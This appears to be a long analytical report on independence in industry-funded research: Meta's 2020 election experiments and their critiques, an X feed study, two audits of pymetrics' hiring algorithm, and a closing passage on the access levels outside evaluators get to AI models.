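| Fewer like-minded sources | Three months | Such content fell by about a third | None detected |
| Account deactivated | Six weeks | Less political participation online | None significant on polarization |
| No political ads | Six weeks | No detectable change in turnout or campaign donations | None detected |
| Fewer untrustworthy sources | Several months | Such content fell by about 70% | None detected |

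About 23,000 Facebook users took part in the chronological-feed experiment, according to González-Bailón and Lazer, two of the project's academics. A parallel experiment covered Instagram. On Facebook, the chronological feed increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. It also slightly reduced the share of content from sources on users' own political side (48.1% instead of 53.7%) and from the other side (18.7% instead of 20.7%).

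Despite these large changes, the two groups did not differ detectably in polarization on political issues, knowledge of the election or self-reported voting. They also did not differ detectably in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The researchers suggested that three months might be too short to show an effect. They also noted that people with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found through ranked feeds, a problem that also affected Twitter's internal audit.

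*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that removing reshared posts from participants' feeds meant they saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan stories. But they also knew less about recent news, although the researchers were unsure whether this would be true of all users.

The experiment on like-minded sources tested the echo chamber idea. In late 2020, about half of what American adults saw on Facebook came from sources that shared their politics and less than 15% from sources with opposing politics, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) had Meta rank posts from like-minded friends, groups and pages lower. They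 found no measurable effect on any of eight preregistered attitudes.

The experiment mostly replaced like-minded sources with ones that were neither like-minded nor opposed, so users saw less they agreed with but not much more they disagreed with. The experiment also depended on a Meta model that predicted users' politics and classed them all as liberal or conservative. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, a critique of the project's methods, argues that other scientists cannot properly replicate findings that rest on a platform's own classifiers.

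### Paying people to leave

The deactivation experiment tested the platforms as a whole, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to stop using one of the two. Meta's researchers and the academics offered a randomly chosen 27% $150 to stay off for six weeks, until just after the election. The others received $25 for staying off for one week, so the experiment measured the effect of about five extra weeks away.

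The researchers reported most effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Leaving Facebook lowered affective polarization by 0.031 standard deviations, or about 0.6 points on a survey scale with a standard deviation of 20 points. Knowledge of recent news fell by 0.098 standard deviations, while the ability to tell true statements from circulating falsehoods rose by 0.042. Any effect on turnout was probably smaller than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

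Some of these figures were statistically significant by the usual test until the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they examined. The correction is sensible, because a study that tests 20 outcomes will on average find one "significant" effect even if there are none. But it also makes a study more likely to report no significant effect, which critics say favoured Meta.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points to the finding that leaving Facebook reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. Before statistical correction, a result at least that strong would have occurred by chance 1.5% of the time if leaving had no effect. The corrected figure was 7.6%, above the study's 5% threshold for significance. Meta had used looser criteria in its earlier research on the benefits of Facebook, accepting anything below 10% in one study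 of well-being.

This comparison shows a double standard across the literature, but not that the 2020 team chose the wrong method. The academics had the final say on methods, and a careful team would probably have corrected its results with or without Meta. The criticism does apply to anyone who reads "not significant" as "no effect". If the estimate for Trump votes was roughly right, Facebook could affect the result of a close election.

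### What later papers added

An April 2025 preprint on emotions used the same deactivation experiment and found that leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 standard deviations. The effect of leaving Instagram was not significant overall after correction, but the estimate for women aged 18 to 24 was larger, at 0.111. The Facebook result points in the same direction as Project Mercury, the internal study that Meta did not publish, but Meta could not have withheld this result on its own.

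In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen participants for six weeks before the election. Their samples contained 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They detected no effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout, campaign contributions or views of the candidates, among Democrats or Republicans. Most presidential ads had targeted the party's own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money, so the ads may have reached few people whose views they could change.

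In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), the researchers cut how much content participants saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70% on both platforms. This also had no measurable effect on the preregistered outcomes. The average user saw little of this content, and a small minority saw most of it. The average effect could therefore be near zero even if the effect on that minority was larger.

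Other papers from the partnership described the whole platform instead of running an experiment, using data that no outsider could have assembled. One covered 208 million American adults and compared the political news that each person could have seen with what Facebook showed them and what they clicked or shared. Liberals and conservatives became more separated at each step. Most sources of misinformation had mainly conservative audiences.

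Another, from December 2024, traced how 12.1 million widely shared posts had spread. Posts that fact-checkers had rated false spread more slowly than other posts but through longer chains of resharing. Older users drove the largest chains.

### Why short experiments can miss an effect

Several people have argued that the experiments were poorly suited to detecting the harms that worry critics of social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect polarization or depression to build up over years of use, so a few weeks away might not reverse either. They compare someone who leaves Facebook for a study to a non-smoker in an office full of smokers, because that person still lives among Facebook users.

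*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials work well when one person's outcome does not depend on other people's, but that polarization is a property of a whole society. For example, if ranking had led newspapers and politicians to write angrier posts, both groups in an experiment would have read them, and comparing the groups would not reveal this effect.

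Wagner told Hendrix that an election campaign is probably the hardest time to find a reduction in polarization. Ideally, the experiments would have begun almost two years earlier, but the opportunity arose only in spring 2020, and the researchers had to rush to design the studies and get ethical approval.

The experiments are still good evidence that a regulator who imposed a chronological feed or banned resharing shortly before an election would be unlikely to make voters noticeably less polarized by polling day, but they are weak evidence about whether Facebook had helped to polarize the country over the previous decade.

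### "Independence by permission"

Wagner spent more than 500 hours watching the project, including 350 online meetings, and conducted 41 interviews. In "Independence by permission", published in *Science* with the first papers, Wagner judged the research rigorous, transparent, ethical and trustworthy, but advised against using the project as a model for other collaborations.

Wagner praised much of the collaboration. It let the academics run experiments that would have been impossible without Meta. The two sides often disagreed about methods, and when they did, the academics decided. Meta's researchers seemed eager to advise on methodological problems, and Wagner saw no sign that they withheld any advice.

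Meta refused to give the leaders of one paper records of who was connected to whom on the platform. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of the academics said that such data would have been useful. A Meta researcher replied that the academics could have used network data, since the team for another of the project's papers had some, though of a different kind.

Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. Former employees had said that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. An outsider who does not know what data a company holds cannot easily ask such a question.

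Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers told Wagner that the experiments on the platforms were the least likely to find large effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. Three of the first four papers reported such experiments, and many headlines said that Facebook was not to blame for polarization. Wagner thought the evidence fitted both a cynical explanation, that the recommendation was public relations, and an innocent one, that these experiments were the quickest to analyse because they did not have to be combined with voter records and other outside data.

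The academics controlled the papers but not the publicity. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the results added to research showing little evidence that the platforms' key features "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner objected that no serious researcher had claimed they were the only cause. Columbia Journalism Review reports that some of the project's researchers and officials at *Science* also thought Meta was overstating the findings. Meta had asked the journal to add a question mark to its headline, "Wired to Split", but the journal declined. Meta had also wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker protested.

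Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner's account suggests a narrower independence, in which the academics wrote what they believed, but about questions and data that Meta had agreed to.

Wagner rejects the model mainly because the independence lasted only as long as Meta allowed it. In Wagner's view, truly independent research would not rely wholly on the company for funding and would give outsiders the raw data. The rules were also hard to copy. Academics in many countries could not afford to work for years without the platform's money, and the American team came from scholars already connected with Social Science One, whom a sceptic might say Meta had vetted in advance. But the team did include longtime critics of the company.

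Wagner wanted laws to protect platform researchers who share information with outsiders. Platform representatives have since suggested the same model to Pierri and colleagues for research under the EU's Digital Services Act. Meta has also continued with voluntary schemes. In 2024 it announced a pilot with the Center for Open Science, an American non-profit, to share some data with selected academics who study well-being.

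### The emergency changes to the feed

The most damaging criticism came a year later and concerned the control group. The experiment compared a chronological feed with Meta's ordinary feed, but Meta altered the ordinary feed for much of that time. The paper did not report the 63 temporary "break-glass" changes that the company made in the weeks around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud.

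Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, tried to estimate how much this mattered. They used another Meta dataset, on views of news links, and sorted more than a thousand news outlets by an independent rating of their accuracy. Untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the rest of the year around the experiment. Ratings from a second service gave similar results.

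The paper on chronological feeds reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of this difference. Readers could have concluded that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation, although the results came from an algorithm that Meta had adjusted for a crisis.

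As a rough calculation, suppose the algorithmic feed showed 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have shown about 78. That would be 22% fewer than the chronological feed, rather than 41% fewer.

The real correction could be smaller, because the experiment was almost half over by 3 November. It could also be larger. The project's paper on how posts spread found that views of large chains of misinformation fell to nearly zero in the two weeks before the election, about when Meta was introducing the measures. The public does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect.

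The 24% figure has weaknesses of its own, some of which Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge. The two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while the experiment counted posts from any account with at least two reports against it. Bagchi and colleagues also compared two periods, so a change in what people wanted to read after the election could explain some of the drop. But a surge in false claims could have hidden part of the measures' effect.

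### How the authors and *Science* responded

According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions during the study. The company and its academic partners also said Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions. The paper had included a caveat that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

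This is a good answer to the suspicion that Meta interfered with the paper, but Bagchi and colleagues complained mainly about what readers were not told. If Meta did inform its partners, the academics share responsibility for the omission. The measures were not secret, since Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* mentioned them when the first papers came out.

*Science* published the criticism with an editorial, "Context matters in social media". Holden Thorp, the journal's editor-in-chief, said the paper did not need a correction. The editors wanted people who cited it before the 2024 election to know about the concerns.

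Thorp's judgement seems right. The changes did not compromise the random assignment, so the paper still fairly compares a chronological feed with the feed Facebook ran that autumn. But they undermine any claim about how much misinformation the algorithm shows in normal times. The experiments on reshares and like-minded sources ran over the same three months, so the same caution applies to them. This problem affects the deactivation experiment less, because it ended on 4 November.

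The finding on polarization is harder to assess. With the normal algorithm, the two feeds would have differed less in untrustworthy content, which gives no particular reason to expect a larger effect on attitudes. Removing most of this content in the 2026 experiment had no measurable effect, which also suggests that it had little influence on the average participant. But the emergency measures may have changed the feed in other ways, and the 2026 experiment took place during the same unusual election.

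Bagchi and colleagues also point out that researchers have to register their plans in advance, but platforms do not have to register changes to their algorithms. A company that knows what researchers will measure, and when, could improve its feed while the study runs. There is no evidence that Meta did this in 2020, when it had an obvious reason to act against false claims about the election. An auditor working with a platform should still ask for a dated log of every major change to the ranking system during the study, and publish it with the results.

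Bagchi and colleagues needed another set of Meta's data to find the problem. They had a data-sharing agreement with the company, but Meta did not fund, oversee or review their work. Meta had not updated that data set since 2022, so nobody could easily repeat their analysis for a more recent election.

### Experiments that needed no permission

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran a similar experiment without the platform's help. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of these, 4,965 completed the final survey.

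Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore study both switching the algorithm off for people used to it and switching it on for people who were not.

Switching the algorithmic feed off had no significant effect on political attitudes, which agrees with the Meta study. Switching it on moved people to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. A combined index of these attitudes shifted 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Neither change had a significant effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with.

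The asymmetry probably comes from the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and some users responded by following conservative activists. When someone later switches to a chronological feed, those activists' posts still appear in it. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore find no effect even if the algorithm has changed people's views.

Nearly everyone on Facebook had used a ranked feed for years before the Meta study, so the academics could test only the effect of removing it. Their result is compatible with a lasting effect from those earlier years, which weakens a common reading of the study.

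A team led by Piccardi took another approach in 2025, using a browser extension to reorder posts within X's ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues report that moving posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or partisan hostility up or down the feed affected how polarized users felt. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain called the work a direct challenge to the Meta study and noted that it used real users during an election campaign.

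It is a challenge only in a loose sense, because too much else differed. The extension moved a particular kind of hostile post, whereas Meta's experiments reordered the whole feed or removed broad categories of content. The chronological feed on Facebook cut uncivil content by almost half without a detectable effect on polarization, but uncivil content is a different category from posts attacking democracy.

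X also differed from Facebook in its owner and its mix of political content. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment outside an election season and measured views on current events, which may shift more easily than party loyalty. To learn which of these differences matters, someone would have to run the same treatment on both platforms at the same time.

Working without permission also limited the study. Its design depended on a setting that X could remove, and the researchers could not see X's logs. To know whether participants had stayed on the assigned feed, they relied largely on self-reports, in which about 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. Only 784 participants ran the browser extension that recorded their feeds before the experiment. The striking results came from the 1,206 participants who had started with a chronological feed, and people who choose such a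 feed may be unusual.

Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, argue that partnerships like Meta's are too rare and selective to meet researchers' needs. They recommend open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own ranking systems and offer them to real users. Researchers there could test the kind of new feed that Meta refused to let the 2020 team invent, though the results might not apply to Facebook's far larger user base.

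## One hiring system examined twice with the vendor's help

Meta's election study ran under a single set of rules, so nobody can tell what the academics would have found under different ones. The hiring-software company pymetrics offers a rough comparison because it opened the same screening system to two teams of university researchers under separate contracts. The first team audited the system in 2020 and reported that it passed. In 2026 the second team reported that, for about one position in ten, the system recommended Black applicants at rates low enough to prompt scrutiny under US discrimination guidelines.

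### How pymetrics screens applicants

Large employers use pymetrics to cut thousands of applications to a number recruiters can read. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics adapted from psychology experiments to measure traits such as altruism, planning and willingness to take risks. A model then compares their play with that of people who already do the job well.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how pymetrics built these models at the time of the first audit:

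1. The employer picks 50 to 100 of its best performers in the role, and they play the games.
2. pymetrics trains a model to tell those employees apart from a sample of past players in its database.
3. It tests the model on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players who have stated their gender and race.
4. If the model favours one group too strongly, pymetrics tries other combinations of game features. If no combination is both accurate and fair enough, it does not deploy a model.
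5. The approved model scores real applicants, and the employer sees whom it recommends.

The models never receive an applicant's race or gender, but the auditors found that demographic groups play the games differently. Depending on the statistical test, 18% to 33% of comparisons between racial groups on individual game features showed a significant difference. If an employer's best performers are mostly white, a model built to identify similar players can therefore favour white applicants without any data on race. pymetrics relies on its test with the bias group to catch this.

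### The four-fifths rule

To decide whether a model is fair enough, pymetrics uses the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that US agencies issued in 1978. Let s be the share of applicants selected from one group, and s* the share selected from the group with the highest rate. The impact ratio is

r = s / s*

and a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. If a model recommends 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the model fails.

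A low ratio can also be bad luck when few people have applied, so investigators add a test of statistical significance. Let n and n* be the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p the share selected from both groups together. Then

z = (s* − s) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/n*))

and the gap counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. With 100 applicants in each group, rates of 60% and 45% give a z of 2.12, which is significant. With 40 in each group, the same rates give 1.34, which is not.

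Failing the rule can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may still be able to defend its selection method during the investigation.

### Five questions and a list of exclusions

In March 2020 pymetrics and Northeastern University agreed on an audit led by the computer scientist Christo Wilson. Wilson and colleagues called it a cooperative audit, because pymetrics took part willingly. They set out to answer five questions:

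- Does the code carry out the four-fifths test as pymetrics' documents describe it?
- Do the models use race or gender as an input?
- Could a client get a biased model past the test by supplying bad data?
- Does pymetrics have safeguards against mistakes or misconduct by its own staff?
- Could the way pymetrics prepares its data make the test misleading?

The two sides agreed in advance that the auditors would not question the choice of the four-fifths rule, the racial and gender categories, or the decision to test models after training. The auditors would also not test combinations of categories, such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance.

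The auditors also did not examine the checks that pymetrics said it made each year of every model against the people who had actually applied. The work plan attached to Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, the contract for the audit, had included a walk-through of the review that pymetrics usually does after a model has been live for 12 months.

### Payment, secrecy and access

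pymetrics paid $104,465 for the audit, as a grant to the university and not as fees to the auditors. Under the contract, the last of three instalments fell due within 30 days of the project's end and the final report within 60. The auditors say that they had received all the money before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics could not have withheld payment over a bad result.

The company could read any publication 30 days in advance and have proprietary information removed. If the auditors found faults, it could use those 30 days to start repairs and have them described in the report. It could not edit the text, and the university kept "full and final editorial control". Anyone can read the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report on Wilson's web page *Algorithm Audits*.

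The auditors tried to keep their tests secret. They told pymetrics which part of the system they would examine and that they might use invented data, but not how they would use it. When they asked for technical help or more data, they did not explain why.

The tests were less secret than this account suggests. The contract's work plan says that the auditors could train a model on a sample that was 90% or 100% white men, and they later tried an attack of this kind. Pymetrics therefore knew about at least one test in advance, though nothing suggests that the company prepared for it.

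pymetrics supplied eight notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its output and written notes. One was the blank template that its data scientists start from. Six came from recent client projects, of which pymetrics had picked five at random and one because the client had wanted extensive changes to the fairness test. The eighth came with the full data behind a finished model, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. For comparison, pymetrics had more than 600 active client projects between January and October 2020.

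### What the first audit found

The code calculated the impact ratio correctly for all seven groups that pymetrics tests, and the training data did not include race, gender or obvious substitutes such as postcodes. The auditors then played the part of a dishonest client who wants a biased model, and supplied training data dominated by particular groups, such as white men. The attack failed because the software either could not produce a model that passed the fairness test or produced one that did.

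The auditors found a weakness in pymetrics' safeguards against its own staff, because nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the fairness test and uploading a model. pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors judged a reasonable protection.

The most detailed work concerned missing data. When a player skipped a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Black players had more gaps than others, so more of their data consisted of estimates rather than real behaviour. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the final report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, compared seven ways of filling gaps. The auditors deleted known values, used each method to estimate them and checked the results. The median did worst. But when the auditors filled the gaps in the bias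 group with better methods and retested pymetrics' model, it still passed the four-fifths rule at the cut-offs pymetrics used.

The auditors could not establish whether the bias group resembled the people who apply for a particular job. The group contained only past players who had chosen to state their race and gender, and they had applied to any of pymetrics's clients. pymetrics supplied its own study of about 40,000 people, which found no sign that some groups were less willing than others to give this information. The auditors found this somewhat reassuring. They added that their concern was of limited importance because the yearly checks on real applicants, which they had not audited, should catch any model that failed in use.

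### The dispute over company influence

FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness in algorithms, published the audit in 2021. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) used it as their main example of research compromised by a conflict of interest. They objected to the company's funding, its influence on the scope, its employees' co-authorship of the paper and its use of the audit in marketing.

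The auditors had expected the objection to payment and conceded it was legitimate. They took the money because few neutral bodies fund such audits. If only unpaid audits counted as objective, they argued, many people without other funding could not afford to become auditors. They added that a precedent of unpaid work, especially by graduate students, would worsen existing power imbalances in universities. The vendor paid the university instead of the auditors, which gave the auditors some institutional oversight.

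Young and colleagues write that the company defined what the auditors could examine, and that the four-fifths rule is a very narrow account of fairness. The auditors had already defended the rule in their paper, writing that US regulators had proposed it and that it gave them a clear standard to check. pymetrics had been interested in testing combinations of race and gender, but the auditors explain that a company could face a legal dispute if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations. As computer scientists, they did not feel qualified to judge the psychology behind the games. They give no comparable reason for leaving out the yearly checks.

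The contract supports a middle position. Under it, the auditors would test whether every model ready for use had an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and whether pymetrics refrained from deploying models it could not bring up to that level. So pymetrics had agreed to the standard, but the auditors chose most of the methods for finding violations.

Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. Its chief executive, Frida Polli, was listed last, a position computer scientists often reserve for the senior author. Wilson and colleagues say that pymetrics contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not write or change the methods or results. The auditors had already written the final report without company co-authors, and then agreed with pymetrics to write a joint paper to reach more readers.

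Comparing the two documents gives some idea of the co-authors' influence. Both reach the same verdict, but they differ on a small point. According to the report, one alternative way of filling gaps produced a model that recognised 77% of the client's high performers instead of 75% and was about as fair. Another produced the fairest model but recognised only 68%. The joint paper's account is more flattering to pymetrics. It says the auditors found no alternative that outperformed the company's model in fairness or predictive performance, and it omits the figures "for brevity". The authors may have meant that no alternative was clearly better on both counts, and the report warns that these results may not hold for other data.

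Young and colleagues also doubt that the paper would have appeared if the results had been bad. The contract protected the auditors' right to publish bad results, so they could have done so without the vendor, but it seems unlikely that the chief executive would have co-authored the paper.

The criticism is strongest on marketing. pymetrics advertised its product as "independently audited", but a buyer could not learn from that phrase who paid for the audit or what the auditors left out. Young and colleagues cite a company blog post from May 2020, when the audit was still under way. The contract allowed pymetrics to announce the audit in a press release before there were any results, but it also required both sides to describe their relationship accurately.

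### Four million real applications

Unlike the first team, the second had the outcomes of real applications. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Each record included the model's score. The researchers, from Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities, counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as pymetrics had advised.

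Employers are very likely to reject applicants whom the software does not recommend, because each position attracts about 2,400 applications on average. But Bommasani and colleagues did not see the employers' final decisions.

They first pooled all the applications, and the system passed. It recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. They then tested each position separately, as the US guidelines require, and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.62%.

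| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

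The positions that failed attracted many applicants, so they account for more than a quarter of Black people's applications. If the system had recommended Black applicants for those positions as often as it recommended the most successful group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320.

Chance is a poor explanation for these results. The researchers corrected for the number of positions they tested, which limited the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without this correction, they would have flagged 136 positions for Black applicants instead of 82. The same method flagged only four positions for white applicants.

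Missing data are a bigger worry. Only 40.2% of applicants had stated their race, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this made them undercount adverse impact, since they had to leave out positions with too few answers. They are probably right about the number of positions with adverse impact, but the rates could be wrong in either direction if people who state their race play the games differently from people who don't.

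The researchers also tested the combinations of race and gender that the first auditors had agreed to leave out. Black women faced adverse impact in 8.5% of positions, a little below the figure for Black applicants overall, but those positions received 43.8% of the applications from Black women.

### How pooling hides a gap

A system can pass overall and still fail for a particular job. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for an analyst job and a sales job.

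| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Sales | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 1,100 of 2,000 (55%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.91 |

The analyst model clearly fails the four-fifths rule. In the pooled figures, most of the gap is offset because the sales model recommends Black applicants at a higher rate than others, but this does not help a Black applicant who wanted to be an analyst. Pooling can also hide a gap when no model favours Black applicants, if they apply more often than others to positions where the model recommends nearly everyone.

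pymetrics' own researchers had published only aggregate results, which showed no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny. Yet the company's written procedure, which the first auditors quote in their final report, says to repeat the test for every combination of position and location. Bommasani and colleagues note that New York City's guidance for its bias-audit law also appears to let vendors pool data from several employers.

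### Rejection by every employer

The second team mainly wanted to know whether pymetrics' models kept rejecting the same people. Applicants can play the games only once every 330 days, so pymetrics reuses their results when they apply to other employers in that period. In 42 cases, employers shared a model, so applying to a second one could not produce a different score.

On average, the system declined to recommend 41.8% of applications. If each decision were independent, a rough calculation suggests that 3% of people who applied to four positions would be recommended for none of them. The actual figure was 10%. It was 4% among people who applied to ten positions, a group of only 522.

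Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to large US companies. The rejections in that experiment fitted the pattern expected from independent decisions. The two studies are not fully comparable, because the economists made their invented applicants equally appealing, whereas some real applicants may suit fewer jobs than others. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality and that this affects their finding about repeated rejection. Their finding on adverse impact does not require such a measure.

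For the next step they needed pymetrics to do the computing. They drew a random sample of 1,000 applicants and asked the company to score them with 495 models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for. pymetrics had changed its infrastructure over the years, so it could produce results for only 939 of them. Each of the 939 received a recommendation from at least 52 models.

Applying for 495 jobs is unrealistic, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. They limited each person to models that had screened someone who applied to at least one of the same positions, about 145 models on average. A person would have to apply to 25 positions to reduce the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

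This part of the research was an auditor-designed study that depended on pymetrics running the right models. The design allows a check on this, because each sampled applicant already had at least one score from a real application, and the same model should give the same score again.

### The two contracts compared

Bommasani and colleagues published their data agreement with names and dates removed. Some of its wording is almost identical to that of the 2020 contract.

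| Clause | 2020 audit contract | Later data agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $104,465 to the university | None |
| Purpose | Test whether models ready for use meet the four-fifths rule | Study whether models favour and reject the same people, plus "various group-level analyses" |
| Company's review | 30 days before publication | 30 days before publication |
| What the company can remove | Its proprietary information | Its confidential information |
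| Delay for a patent application | Up to 30 more days | Up to 30 more days |
| Bad findings | Company can start repairs and have them described | Company can start repairs and have them described |
| Control of the text | University has the final say; company may not edit | Researchers are free to publish; company may suggest a format |
| Publicity | Company may use the university's name in one press release | Neither side may use the other's name in publicity without consent |
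| Jobs with competitors | Lead auditor must sign a non-compete agreement | No restriction |
| Ending the agreement | 90 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| Legal claims | University's liability to the company limited to the contract price | University must cover the company's losses from its use of the data |

Neither contract gave pymetrics a veto over the findings. The later agreement also required the company to let the researchers disclose enough about the data to report their results completely and accurately. Without that term, a company could label an unfavorable figure confidential and have it removed.

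The later agreement improved the researchers' position in only some respects. pymetrics could have ended it with a month's notice and required them to return or destroy the data, and the university took on more legal risk. The two differences that favoured independence were the lack of payment and the tighter rule on publicity.

The two agreements differ most importantly in their purpose clauses. The 2020 contract committed the auditors to two conditions about models that were ready for use. The later agreement described a broad research topic, and its general phrase about group-level analyses allowed the test of each position, which produced the most damaging result.

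### Why both findings can be true

The first team checked whether pymetrics tested its models properly before using them, and the second measured what happened when real people applied, so a model can pass the first check and still fail the second.

One likely reason is that the bias group may not resemble the applicants for a particular job, a problem the first auditors had raised but could not resolve. A model might treat Black and white players alike in a worldwide database of past players but differently among applicants for engineering jobs in one city. pymetrics also used 555 models for 1,746 positions, so a model that suited one pool of applicants may have screened several others. Even if the company did its yearly checks, a failing model could have stayed in use for months before anyone noticed. The published evidence does not show which of these mattered most.

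The two audits also covered different periods and products. The first team examined standard code from the summer of 2020 and said that its results did not cover versions customised for particular clients. The second team's records span four years and are not separated into standard and customised versions. Bommasani and colleagues do not say that the first auditors made a mistake. They cite the audit to support pymetrics' claim that it designs its models to avoid adverse impact, and they thank Wilson for comments.

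The first team's final report goes too far in one sentence, which says that pymetrics' process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule" for gender and race. The auditors had evidence for this only in the bias group, and mainly for the one model whose data they had received. They refer readers to the audit's limitations in the same passage, but a hurried client could easily take the sentence as a promise about real applicants.

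The two studies cannot show whether payment influenced the first one, because both the payment and the scope changed between them. The change in scope is enough to explain the different results, since even an unpaid auditor with the same eight notebooks could not have measured how the system treated applicants to 1,746 positions. The studies do show that freedom to publish protects only findings on the questions a contract allows the auditor to study. An auditor of a similar system should ask for outcomes by position before agreeing to the other terms, and a buyer who reads "independently audited" should look for the list of what the audit excluded.

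Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on the new findings. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their work may discourage other vendors from sharing data or even collecting applicants' race. They know of no practical way to get comparable records from another vendor, so they could not test whether pymetrics' competitors do better or worse.

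## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Each of pymetrics' models performed a single task, so researchers could count whom it recommended. A general-purpose model such as Anthropic's Claude can write software, answer medical questions or help build its successor, and no single set of outcomes would show whether it is safe. Outside evaluators try to find out what such a model can do, whether it behaves as its developer intends, and whether the developer's claims about risk are justified. Some of the models they most want to examine are available only to the company's staff.

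### What each level of access allows

If an evaluator asks a model how to break into a power company's network and the model refuses, the conclusions the evaluator can draw depend on the access the developer has given.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator can conclude | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Send the same requests as any customer | How the product responds to users | Whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard blocked the answer |
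| API with safeguards removed | Repeat the test without filters or trained refusals | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Whether more skilful prompting would get more out of it |
| Internal documents and staff | Read test results and question the people who produced them | Whether the developer's claims follow from its evidence | Whether the records are complete |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Inspect the model's internal layers or retrain it | Whether the model's internal workings fit its answers | Whether customers get the same model |

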